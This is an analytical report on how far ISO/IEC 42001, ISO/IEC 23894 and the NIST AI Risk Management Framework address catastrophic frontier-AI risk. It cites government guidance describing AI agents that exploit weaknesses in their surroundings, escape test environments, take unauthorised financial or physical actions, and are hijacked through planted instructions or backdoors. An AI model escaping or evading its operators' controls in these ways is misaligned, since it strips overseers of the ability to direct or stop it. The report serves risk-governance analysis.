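# Do ISO/IEC and NIST Risk Standards Address Catastrophic Risks from Frontier AI Models?

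## What are these standards, and what would it mean for them to address catastrophic risk?

ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are the best-known general documents on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. International standards bodies published the two ISO/IEC documents in 2023, and a United States government agency published the framework the same year. A bank or a hospital can follow them, and so can a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers may also create catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large, hard-to-reverse harm to society, such as mass casualties. A document can give sound management advice without obliging a developer to look for that kind of risk, limit it or act on it.

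### The three documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, are made up of national standards bodies. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which IEC (2023) calls the world's first AI management system standard. A management-system standard concerns how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for what, which risks staff must assess and what records they keep. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are requirements, so an outside auditor can check a company against them, and BSI, the British standards body, describes the system as certifiable on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and is not a test result for any model. The standard applies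 to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, "regardless of size, type and nature", according to the scope clause of the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which reproduces the international text unchanged.

The same subcommittee wrote ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, and adds AI-specific advice where the drafters thought it necessary. Organisations can adapt that advice to their own circumstances. Because the document contains recommendations and not requirements, an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it.

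The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, produced the AI Risk Management Framework after Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, not specific to any sector and "use-case agnostic". The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) carries a notice that a new version is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those deletions bears on mass-casualty risk. Nine trade associations wrote to Commerce officials in February 2026 to defend the framework's core structure and praised it for being voluntary and non-prescriptive, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations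 ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

The three overlap by design. NIST publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework to parts of other documents, and one of the first two was for ISO/IEC 23894.

An ISO standard begins as a committee draft, which circulates among the national bodies on the relevant technical committee until they reach consensus. It then becomes a draft international standard, which at least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve, and the final draft goes to a last vote under the same rule (ISO, 2026). Slightly more than a quarter of the voters can therefore block a draft. This seems likely to favour wording that very different countries and industries can accept, which usually rules out hard numerical limits.

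These standards are voluntary. ISO and IEC cannot compel a company to follow them, and neither can NIST when it issues a framework of this sort. Any obligation has to come from elsewhere, such as a legislature that orders firms to comply with a standard or accepts compliance as evidence of reasonable care, or a customer that makes certification a condition of a contract. Without something like that, a frontier developer could ignore all three documents without breaking any rule.

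### Frontier models and the ways they could cause catastrophe

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI risk standards, including both ISO/IEC documents, primarily address narrow systems and were largely developed before general-purpose AI arrived. The drafter of a standard for a narrow system, such as one that reads X-rays, can start from its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no comparably short list of uses.

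The most useful public source of current examples is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It gives guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act on their own. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "AI" in official communications.

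A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do, or help someone do, something that could cause catastrophic harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The agencies use cyber as their example, advising developers to build controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent's escape from a badly configured test environment is not a catastrophe, but the same skill could do very serious damage if applied to a hospital network or a power grid.

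Severe misuse occurs when people deliberately use a model to cause catastrophic harm. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting hidden instructions in the material it reads, or by secretly building a back door into the model, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, because a person was behind them. Using the hijacked agent to attack a city's water supply would therefore be severe misuse.

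Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct or stop it. The agencies define a less severe event, the "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor any attacker instructed, and in doing so compromise the limits the operator had set. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of physical machinery. An operator may well notice such an incident and restore control within minutes by shutting the agent down. If the operator cannot restore control, the incident becomes a loss of control.

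### How risk management works

Nearly every risk standard follows the same sequence, and ISO 31000 contains the usual version of it. Take a cold-storage warehouse that uses ammonia as its refrigerant and stands next to a housing estate. Ammonia is toxic, and a large leak could injure the neighbours. (The figures below are invented.)

The owner begins by setting the scope and the risk criteria. The scope is the refrigeration plant, including its effects beyond the fence. Risk criteria are the reference points an organisation uses to judge how significant a risk is. The owner's criterion is that the chance of a leak that puts a neighbour in hospital must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. This limit reflects the owner's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation or a society is prepared to bear. It is also a risk threshold, because it is stated as a likelihood and a severity.

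The next step is identification, which means looking for things that could go wrong. An engineer lists a worn valve, a forklift hitting a pipe and a power cut that stops the ventilation fans.

Risk analysis means estimating how large each risk is. Suppose a valve of this age fails about once in 50 years, and in one failure out of ten the gas reaches the houses before anyone closes the line. The yearly chance of gas reaching the houses because the valve failed is 1/50 × 1/10, or about 1 in 500.

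Evaluation compares the result with the criterion. One in 500 is twenty times the limit, so the owner has to do something.

The owner then treats the risk, which means taking steps to reduce it. The owner fits a better valve, which fails once in 200 years, and an automatic shut-off that stops nine leaks out of ten. The risk falls to 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 20,000. This is the residual risk, the risk left after the safeguards, and for the valve alone it is under the limit. Because the limit applies to the total, the owner must also treat the risks from the forklift and the power cut. Afterwards the owner monitors the plant and repeats the process when something changes.

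The owner's decision in this example depended almost entirely on the limit of 1 in 10,000. With a limit of 1 in 100, the same engineering data would have led the owner to keep the old valve. ISO 31000 contains no such number. Under clause 6.3.4, the organisation specifies how much risk it may take, "relative to objectives" (ISO, 2018).

### Two definitions of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), published as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be positive or negative, so an unexpected jump in sales counts as a risk. The definition suits a general standard because every organisation has objectives and faces uncertainty.

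Product-safety engineers use a different definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so possible gains don't count as risk. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the basis for judging what is tolerable comes from outside the company.

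Both definitions are in everyday use, sometimes within the same industry. For example, the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) includes both in its glossary. The *Risk* entry for the Common Safety Method, part of EU rail safety law, combines how often harmful accidents occur with how severe the harm is, while the *Risk* entry on safety culture repeats the ISO 31000 definition word for word.

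The two definitions give much the same answer for a leak that only ruins the owner's stock, but different answers for one that harms outsiders. Suppose the worst possible ammonia release has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year and would do $500 million of harm to the neighbourhood, and the warehouse company is worth $5 million. The expected harm is $25,000 a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $250 a year, a hundredth of the expected harm. An owner who looks only at the effect on the company's finances will underinvest in valves even if the arithmetic is correct.

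Insurance illustrates the same point. Ziosi and colleagues note that "treatment" in ISO 31000 includes options that do not reduce harm, such as transferring the risk to somebody else. A liability policy protects the warehouse owner's finances but not the neighbours' lungs. Ziosi and colleagues therefore use the term "mitigation" instead. They borrow the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content, because they consider protecting human life the primary objective with frontier AI. A frontier developer is in a similar position to the warehouse owner, on a larger scale. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would not be the developer's customers, staff or shareholders, and the damage could exceed the value of any company.

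ISO 31000 advises organisations to consider their obligations and stakeholders' views when setting risk criteria, and to weigh consequences for people outside the organisation when evaluating a risk. A company can make "injure nobody" one of its objectives, but the standard's definition of risk does not require it to. ISO/IEC 42001 has a broad definition of risk close to ISO 31000's, with a note that permits an organisation to adopt Guide 51's definition.

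Guide 51 requires a probability of harm, but an event that has never happened has no accident records from which to estimate one. ISO acknowledges in ISO 31000 that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe. Guide 51 also sets no limit on tolerable risk. Drafters may base that limit on society's values, but also on cost-effectiveness and what is achievable. ISO/IEC lets each drafting committee decide whether to assess the risk itself, for known and specific hazards, or leave the assessment to the companies that use the standard.

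### The four tests

To "address" catastrophic risk could mean almost anything, from a passing mention to a ban. Four questions make it more definite:

- Does the document name the catastrophic risk?
- Does it require an assessment of that risk?
- Does it set a limit, or require the developer to set one?
- Does it tie crossing the limit to an action?

A safety code for cold stores would pass all four tests if it mentioned toxic releases that reach the neighbours, required owners to estimate how likely these releases are, set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and required any plant above that limit to shut down until repaired.

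To address catastrophic risks, a standard would first have to name them, because a general duty to consider "all relevant risks" depends on somebody thinking of the right ones. It would also have to require companies to assess those risks. Advice to do so is useful, but a company can decline it and still claim to follow the document.

For a frontier model, the limit can be a risk threshold, like the warehouse owner's, or a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards or a halt. Developers tend to find capability easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. It also matters who chooses the limit. A document that requires a developer to write down its own limit passes this test only weakly, because the developer can choose a lax one.

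Action is the test that a well-run process can most easily fail. When an evaluation under ISO 31000 shows a risk above the criteria, the organisation chooses from a list of possible decisions that includes considering treatment, doing more analysis and reconsidering the objectives. A developer could find that its model had passed a dangerous level, record the fact, commission further study and carry on training without departing from the guidance.

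## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 require of a frontier developer?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to assess the risks of its AI systems but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 23894 only gives advice on assessing and managing those risks. ISO sells both documents, but the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 is publicly available in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. The free material on ISO/IEC 23894 is limited to the introduction, the list of contents, a preview that runs from clause 1 into clause 5, and a NIST crosswalk that gives the titles of the later clauses.

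Europe uses the same wording. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without modification in February 2024, and the catalogue entry *Information technology* (iTeh Standards, 2026) lists a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Criteria and risk assessment

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall", so the organisation must establish risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The organisation writes those criteria itself.

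For guidance on the amount of risk, a note to the clause refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 and to ISO/IEC 38507, a guide to AI for governing bodies such as boards. Under clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 23894, the governing body defines the overall risk appetite and delegates the rest to management. Clause 6.3.4 of the same document, "Defining risk criteria", is about a page long and extends the ISO 31000 clause under which the organisation specifies how much risk it may take. The law firm Michalsons reports in its summary of the guidance that organisations can consider their own capacity to mitigate AI risks. These documents therefore leave a developer's risk limit to its own board.

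Clause 6.1.1 also requires the organisation to determine its risks according to the system's domain, its intended use and the organisation's circumstances. The intended use of a general-purpose model is something like "help people with their work", which does not include a biological attack.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment process to identify risks "that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and the organisation also sets those objectives. A developer that has made public safety an objective will almost automatically identify mass-casualty misuse as a risk, but one whose objectives concern only accuracy and customer satisfaction may not.

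The next step is stricter, because the organisation must assess the potential consequences of every identified risk for itself, for individuals and for societies. A conforming firm therefore cannot count only its own losses, as the warehouse owner could under ISO 31000. It must also assess the "realistic likelihood" of each risk where applicable, determine the level of risk and compare the result with its criteria. Clause 8.2 requires the firm to repeat the whole assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur.

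### Impact assessment and foreseeable misuse

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, on impact assessment, comes closest to addressing severe misuse. The developer must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Clause 8.4 requires it to repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.

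The standard does not define "foreseeable misuse". A developer that has not yet tested a model might argue that a mass-casualty attack carried out with a chatbot's help is too remote to foresee. I doubt that argument would hold once the developer's own staff have measured how much the model helps. The duty is therefore strictest for developers that test for dangerous capabilities, and no clause requires them to run such tests. A developer that adopts Control A.6.2.4 must define how it will verify and validate a system, but it chooses the measures itself.

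Loss of control fits clause 6.1.4 less well. An agent can break out of a test environment before deployment, outside any intended use and without anyone misusing it. The clause's first sentence covers consequences of the "development" of AI systems, which gives an auditor some basis for insisting that the assessment cover loss of control, but the sentence that lists what the assessment must determine does not mention development.

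ISO/IEC 42005 is a companion document with guidance on impact assessments. It covers misuse in more depth, judging by NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which compares a draft of it with NIST's framework. The draft had clauses on unintended uses, reasonably foreseeable misuse and an approval process. NIST found no match in it for any of the four categories under "Manage", the part of its framework on responding to risks. A developer could use ISO/IEC 42005 to assess how its model might contribute to a pandemic, but would need other guidance on how to respond to that risk.

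### Which hazards appear in the text

The full text of ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, catastrophe or loss of control. The word "cybersecurity" appears once, in the title of another standard listed in the bibliography. The text covers attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model stealing, but not attacks that a model might carry out or help with.

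Misuse appears several times, mostly in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing controls. Organisations should analyse how people can misuse their systems to harm society. The examples are election interference, deepfakes that lead to unrest, and systems that shut people out of loans or insurance. Annex B also mentions deaths, but these result from malfunctions, as with self-driving cars. "National security" appears in a list of areas where AI can affect society.

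Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires every certified organisation, including a frontier developer, to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but the standard has no equivalent requirement for pandemics.

The closest material on loss of control is a handful of practical items. The guidance on development processes includes "usability and controllability" among the points to consider. Users may need to know how and when to override a system, and a plan for managing failures can include rolling the system back or turning off some of its features. These are sensible measures that would help an operator who still has control to stop a small incident from growing, but they do not cover an agent that gets around attempts to shut it down.

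Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and seven sources of risk, including complex environments, poor data, faulty hardware, lack of transparency and immature technology. It is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements, and the organisation decides which entries are relevant. Almost all of the risk sources are reasons a system might work badly. A model with good data and reliable hardware can still give accurate instructions for an attack, and it becomes more dangerous as it performs better. No entry in Annex C covers that case. The closest entry to loss of control is "level of automation", which consists of one sentence on how automation can affect safety, fairness or security.

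ISO/IEC 23894 has its own annexes of objectives (Annex A) and risk sources (Annex B). Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for more detail on "these objectives and risk sources", so the two sets evidently cover the same ground, and a bioweapons entry in the more detailed ISO/IEC 23894 set would be surprising. Neither the previewed clauses nor the titles of the later clauses and annexes mention biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control or misuse.

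Some of the previewed advice would still be useful to a frontier developer. ISO/IEC warns that historical information on AI can be limited and that expectations can change quickly. It advises developers to track how people go on to use their systems and to watch for previously unknown risks. It also notes that some systems can adapt "on their own". A team that took these points seriously would probably test for dangerous capabilities, although none of the advice mentions them.

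### Treating risks and leaving out controls

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to select risk treatment options after its assessment and determine which controls it needs. The organisation must compare these controls with the reference list in Annex A to check for omissions, and decide whether it needs any beyond that list. Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, including policies, data, impact assessment and relations with suppliers. None of the controls is specific to dangerous capabilities.

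An organisation may leave out any Annex A control if it justifies the exclusion in a "statement of applicability", where it must also justify the controls it includes. One acceptable reason is that the risk assessment found the control unnecessary. This is somewhat circular, because the organisation wrote the criteria for that assessment.

A developer can exclude controls in Annex A but not requirements in the main text. It could drop control A.5.5, on assessing societal impacts, but clause 6.1.4 would still require it to assess consequences for societies. Annex B is looser than Annex A, because a developer can ignore its guidance without explaining why.

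Once the plan is ready, "designated management" must approve it and accept the residual risk. The clause does not require these managers to sit on the board or be independent of the product team. It also does not state that the residual risk must fall within the organisation's own criteria.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What it covers | Who decides | Hazard or limit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 | Risk criteria | The organisation | None |
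| 6.1.2, 8.2 | Risk assessment | The organisation | None |
| 6.1.3, 8.3 | Treatment and residual risk | Designated management | None |
| 6.1.4, 8.4 | Impact on people and societies | The organisation | Foreseeable misuse in general; no limit |
| Annex A | 38 reference controls | The organisation, with reasons for exclusions | No specific catastrophic hazard; no limit |
| Annex B | Guidance on the controls | The organisation | Examples such as deepfakes and self-driving cars; no limit |
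| Annex C | Possible objectives and risk sources | The organisation | General sources such as poor data; no limit |

NIST's comparison of its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 points the same way. NIST matched "organizational risk tolerances" to clause 6.1.1. For the decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, it listed only items from Annex B. The go/no-go decision, which matters most for a dangerous model, has its nearest counterpart in optional guidance. (Clause 6.1.3 arguably belongs on that list too, since a manager who refuses to accept the residual risk can hold up a release.)

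### A developer that conforms and releases anyway

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, has built a new model and wants to sell access to it. Tarn gives 20 biology graduates the model and another 20 only web search, and sets both groups a planning task relevant to a biological attack. Experts judge 11 of the first group's plans workable and 4 of the second's. The success rate is 55% with the model and 20% without it, so the model gives real help.

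*Scope (4.3).* Tarn sets the boundaries of its own management system. The standard lets the system cover only part of an organisation, so Tarn could limit it to its customer-service products, for example. Suppose Tarn includes the new model anyway.

*Criteria (6.1.1).* Tarn scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each, multiplies the two, and treats 15 or more as unacceptable. Many companies use a grid like this. A likelihood of 1 means less than a 1 in 100 chance a year, and a severity of 5 means more than 100 deaths.

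*Impact assessment (6.1.4).* Tarn has measured the misuse, so it can't call the misuse unforeseeable. Tarn documents that the model could contribute to an attack that kills 50,000 people.

*Risk assessment (6.1.2).* Tarn's experts put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 500 a year. That is an expected 100 deaths a year (50,000 ÷ 500), but on Tarn's grid the risk scores 1 for likelihood × 5 for severity = 5, well within the acceptable range. A billing fault that overcharges customers most weeks scores 5 × 3 = 15, which is unacceptable. Tarn has still met the clause's requirement to compare its results with its criteria.

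*Treatment (6.1.3).* Tarn adds a filter that blocks suspicious biology questions. Tarn then checks Annex A and finds that it has not omitted any applicable control. The head of product, whom Tarn has designated for this, approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

The deployment control (A.6.2.5) obliges Tarn to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Tarn requires the filter to block 90% of a set of test questions and the head of product to sign off. Both requirements are met, and Tarn releases the model.

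After release, users find a way round the filter. Clause 8.3 requires Tarn to review the risk treatment, revalidate it and update the treatment plan, but does not require Tarn to withdraw the model in the meantime.

Tarn has arguably conformed at every step, but several clauses would have made things harder for it. Clause 6.1.2 requires a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and a competent auditor could object that a grid that gives 100 deaths and 50,000 deaths the same score is not valid. The standard's definitions require all identified risks to appear in the statement of applicability, so the biological risk would be documented alongside the measures meant to address it. Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends protecting people who use it from reprisals. A manager who signs off on a mass-casualty risk after staff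 have objected in writing takes on some personal exposure, and so may hesitate.

Clause 5.2 can also bring in outside rules, because it requires the company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a law prohibited the release, Tarn could not decide the matter by its own criteria.

Tarn's own promises would have constrained it most. Suppose its release requirements had prohibited deployment of any model that raised the success rate on this task by more than 10 percentage points. The measured rise is 35 points, so releasing the model would break this rule, and with control A.6.2.5 in force an auditor could record a nonconformity. In this way, ISO/IEC 42001 can give some outside backing to a frontier safety framework, the developer's own published policy on dangerous capabilities. This seems to me the best case for the standard as a safety tool, but it depends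 on the developer writing a strict rule and keeping it. Clause 6.3 requires only that Tarn change its management system "in a planned manner", so Tarn could raise the limit to 40 points at a minuted meeting and release the model the following week.

The guidance does little to stop an organisation from relaxing its own requirements. When a system cannot meet its documented evaluation criteria, Annex B recommends that the organisation "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which can include reconsidering the performance requirements. Annex B accepts that a project may have to end, but its example is a project that becomes unaffordable.

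### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the company's management system within a stated scope. According to the audit firm Schellman, a company seeking certification needs to show that it has a documented process for assessing the likelihood and impact of risks, considering their consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and comparing the results with risk criteria.

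At Tarn, the auditor would look for the criteria, the assessment, the statement of applicability and the head of product's signature, and would check that staff follow the process. The standard does not require the auditor to repeat the biology experiment. An auditor who thought Tarn's limit was far too lax would have trouble finding a clause to cite, apart from the requirement for valid results.

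Risk scoring depends heavily on judgement. BSI author Adams reports in the post *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001 to identify and manage AI* that early adopters want to treat AI risks like any other risk but find them more subjective. Two developers with identical test results could score the likelihood at 1 and 3 respectively and both keep their certificates.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including requirements for auditors' competence and the conduct of audits. It should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable and harder to obtain from an auditor who knows nothing about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 still lets the client decide how much risk to accept.

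Frontier developers seek these certificates. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification for its AI management system. A certificate's value as evidence about catastrophic risk depends heavily on its scope. A management system that covers only the sale and support of finished products could leave out the training runs and pre-release tests where a developer would first find a dangerous capability. A certificate that covers model development is considerably stronger evidence, because clause 6.1.4 then applies to the models while the developer can still change them.

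### The four tests

| Test | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the catastrophic risk? | No | Not in the public text |
| Requires an assessment of it? | Partly, through foreseeable misuse and consequences for societies | No; recommends risk assessment in general |
| Sets a limit, or requires the developer to set one? | Requires the developer to set its own criteria | No; recommends that the organisation define criteria |
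| Ties crossing the limit to an action? | No, unless the developer writes such a rule itself | No |

The "partly" in the second row is the most debatable entry. On misuse, "yes" seems closer to the truth for any leading developer, because by 2026 none of them can plausibly claim not to have foreseen it. A strict reader would still put "no", because a developer that never tests for biological misuse may never document the risk. The case for "yes" is weaker for loss of control, because no phrase in clause 6.1.4 plainly covers a system acting against its operator's wishes.

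## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework say about catastrophic risk?

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework contains the phrase "catastrophic risks". NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents such a risk, but declines to specify how much risk is too much. Whether the framework would hold back a frontier developer depends on how the advice to stop is applied without a defined threshold.

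### The four functions

Part 1 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) discusses what AI risk is and why it is hard to measure. Part 2, the "Core", divides risk management into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and company culture, and runs through the other three functions.
- Map means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
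- Measure means testing the system and tracking its risks.
- Manage means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead at all.

In the warehouse example, the engineer's listing of the worn valve is mapping, estimating the 1 in 500 chance is measuring, and fitting the better valve is managing. Govern would cover who in the company may set the limit and who is accountable for it.

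The functions divide into 19 numbered categories, which divide into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a state the organisation should reach rather than giving an instruction. Govern 2.3, for example, is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

NIST warns that the Core is not a checklist, and lets organisations choose which categories and subcategories to apply. A developer could therefore leave out the subcategory on risk tolerance and still truthfully claim to use the framework. NIST also publishes the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for achieving the Core's outcomes. The Playbook is voluntary too, and users choose which suggestions to follow.

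None of the 72 subcategories mentions weapons, catastrophe or loss of control, but several would help a developer that was already worried about them. Map 5.1 calls for documenting the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. Most of the evidence it lists comes from the past, such as earlier uses of similar systems and public incident reports, and is little help with an attack that has never happened. It also allows "other data", which could include tests for dangerous capabilities. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques, and Manage 2.3 covers responding to previously unknown risks.

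Manage 2.4 comes closest to addressing loss of control. It calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose behaviour is inconsistent with their intended use. A developer that followed this advice would have a way to switch off a misbehaving agent, but the subcategory does not cover the harder case of an agent that interferes with attempts to shut it down.

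### Risk tolerance and the decision to proceed

Govern 1.3 calls for processes to determine "the needed level of risk management activities based on the organization's risk tolerance". A company with a high tolerance therefore accepts more risk and also does less of the checking that might reveal how large the risk is. A developer whose board tolerates a lot of risk could conclude that ordinary software testing is enough and never run a biology experiment like the one at Tarn, the hypothetical developer from the previous section. Measure 1.3 has the same weakness, because it calls for consulting outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

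Map 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It does not specify who should set the tolerance, whether to express it as a number, or whether mass-casualty harm needs a limit of its own. Researchers at UC Berkeley have since written additions to this subcategory for general-purpose AI. Even without those additions, documentation has some value, because a board that writes down its tolerance for mass-casualty risk may have to defend it later.

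Manage 1.1 is the decision on whether an AI system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". This covers training as well as release. The subcategory does not specify any grounds for deciding against proceeding. NIST also describes an earlier go/no-go decision, after the Map function and before most of the testing, but sets no fixed criterion for it either.

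Under Measure 2.6, the developer should demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001 has no such condition. NIST's condition applies only to systems that the developer is about to deploy, so it may not cover a model that is still in training or that only the developer's own staff use.

Tarn could satisfy all four of these subcategories, provided that nobody challenges its grid or the claim that the model is safe. Its executives would document the limit on the grid as the company's risk tolerance, record that the biological risk falls well within it, and determine that deployment should proceed.

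### The advice to stop

NIST states in Part 1 that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives", a definition adapted from ISO vocabulary. Under this definition, a frontier developer's risk tolerance is the company's readiness to bear a risk that would fall mostly on other people.

NIST does not set a risk tolerance itself because acceptable risk depends heavily on context, organisations have different priorities and resources, and tolerances are likely to change as systems and norms do. It says organisations should follow any tolerances that regulators, their sector or their profession have already established. Where none exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance", with no constraint in that sentence beyond "reasonable".

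NIST concedes that if people cannot work out how to specify risk tolerances for some kinds of AI, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Frontier AI looks like one of those contexts. A developer that agrees cannot also offer its use of the framework as strong evidence that it has catastrophic risk under control.

In a passage on prioritising risks, NIST says that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" when an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels". It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

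There is a good argument that this is a limit, because NIST lists catastrophic risk as an example of unacceptable risk and makes no exception for companies willing to bear it. On this reading, organisations can set their own tolerance for ordinary harms but not for catastrophic risk. The advice also covers development, so a developer should pause a training run as well as a launch.

The difficulty is the word "present". NIST's definition of risk, like Guide 51's, combines probability with severity. An imminent impact is by definition likely, and an actual harm is certain, but a catastrophic risk can be present at any probability. Suppose that Tarn's experts had given one of three estimates for the attack that kills 50,000 people:

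| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Is a catastrophic risk "present"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | Almost everyone would agree that it is |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | Disputed |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | Most people would probably disagree |

NIST does not say how probable a catastrophic risk must be to count as "present." It evidently did not mean any chance above zero, because the same passage warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. Under that reading, the advice would also stop most frontier development. Developers have to choose the threshold themselves, which amounts to setting a risk tolerance.

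The condition for restarting has the same gap, because development can resume once the risks are "sufficiently managed" and nobody outside the company has to agree that they are. If Tarn adds its filter for suspicious biology questions, its head of product can declare the risk sufficiently managed the same day.

So the advice to stop works as a limit in the extreme case, where a developer's own staff agree that catastrophe is likely, but does little in disputed cases like that of Tarn's model. Its position in the document also weakens it, because a compliance team working through the Core table by table will find no mention of catastrophic risk at Manage 1.1. A developer could give the advice a definite trigger by setting a capability threshold and declaring that any model crossing it presents a catastrophic risk, though the developer would be choosing that threshold itself.

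An earlier NIST concept paper for the framework stated that work on "catastrophic risks to society" should consider the aggregate risk from unlikely but severe effects, and the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned, meaning that they pursue what people intend. While NIST was still drafting the framework, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed guidance on such risks.

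Aggregate risk matters because each organisation sets its risk tolerance separately. If 20 developers each ran an independent 1 in 500 yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4% a year, even though each developer could be within its own documented tolerance.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile is a document that adapts a general framework to one kind of system or sector. NIST released the Generative AI Profile, numbered NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, under an executive order by President Biden. It covers models that produce text, images, code and other content, a category that includes frontier models. NIST lists twelve risks that such models create or make worse:

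- CBRN information or capabilities (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear)
- confabulation, or confident falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, such as relying too much on a system
- information integrity, including disinformation campaigns
- information security
- intellectual property
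- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, such as poorly vetted suppliers

CBRN weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical. The list does not rank risks by severity, so a developer cannot use it to distinguish a risk that could kill thousands of people from one that concerns copyright.

The risk with CBRN weapons is that a model makes it easier to obtain harmful information or design capabilities related to these weapons or to other dangerous materials. NIST called this category "CBRN Information" in its draft, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in its June comments. The final title added "or Capabilities", which is useful because a model that designs a new toxic molecule does more than retrieve information.

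NIST judged that the danger was mostly in the future. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, but a language model could help people without scientific training analyse and combine it. Research available at the time found that models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" with biological threats. NIST concluded that the models of that period did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. It added that making and using such a weapon still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure, so the effect of AI depends on which of these barriers holds attackers back.

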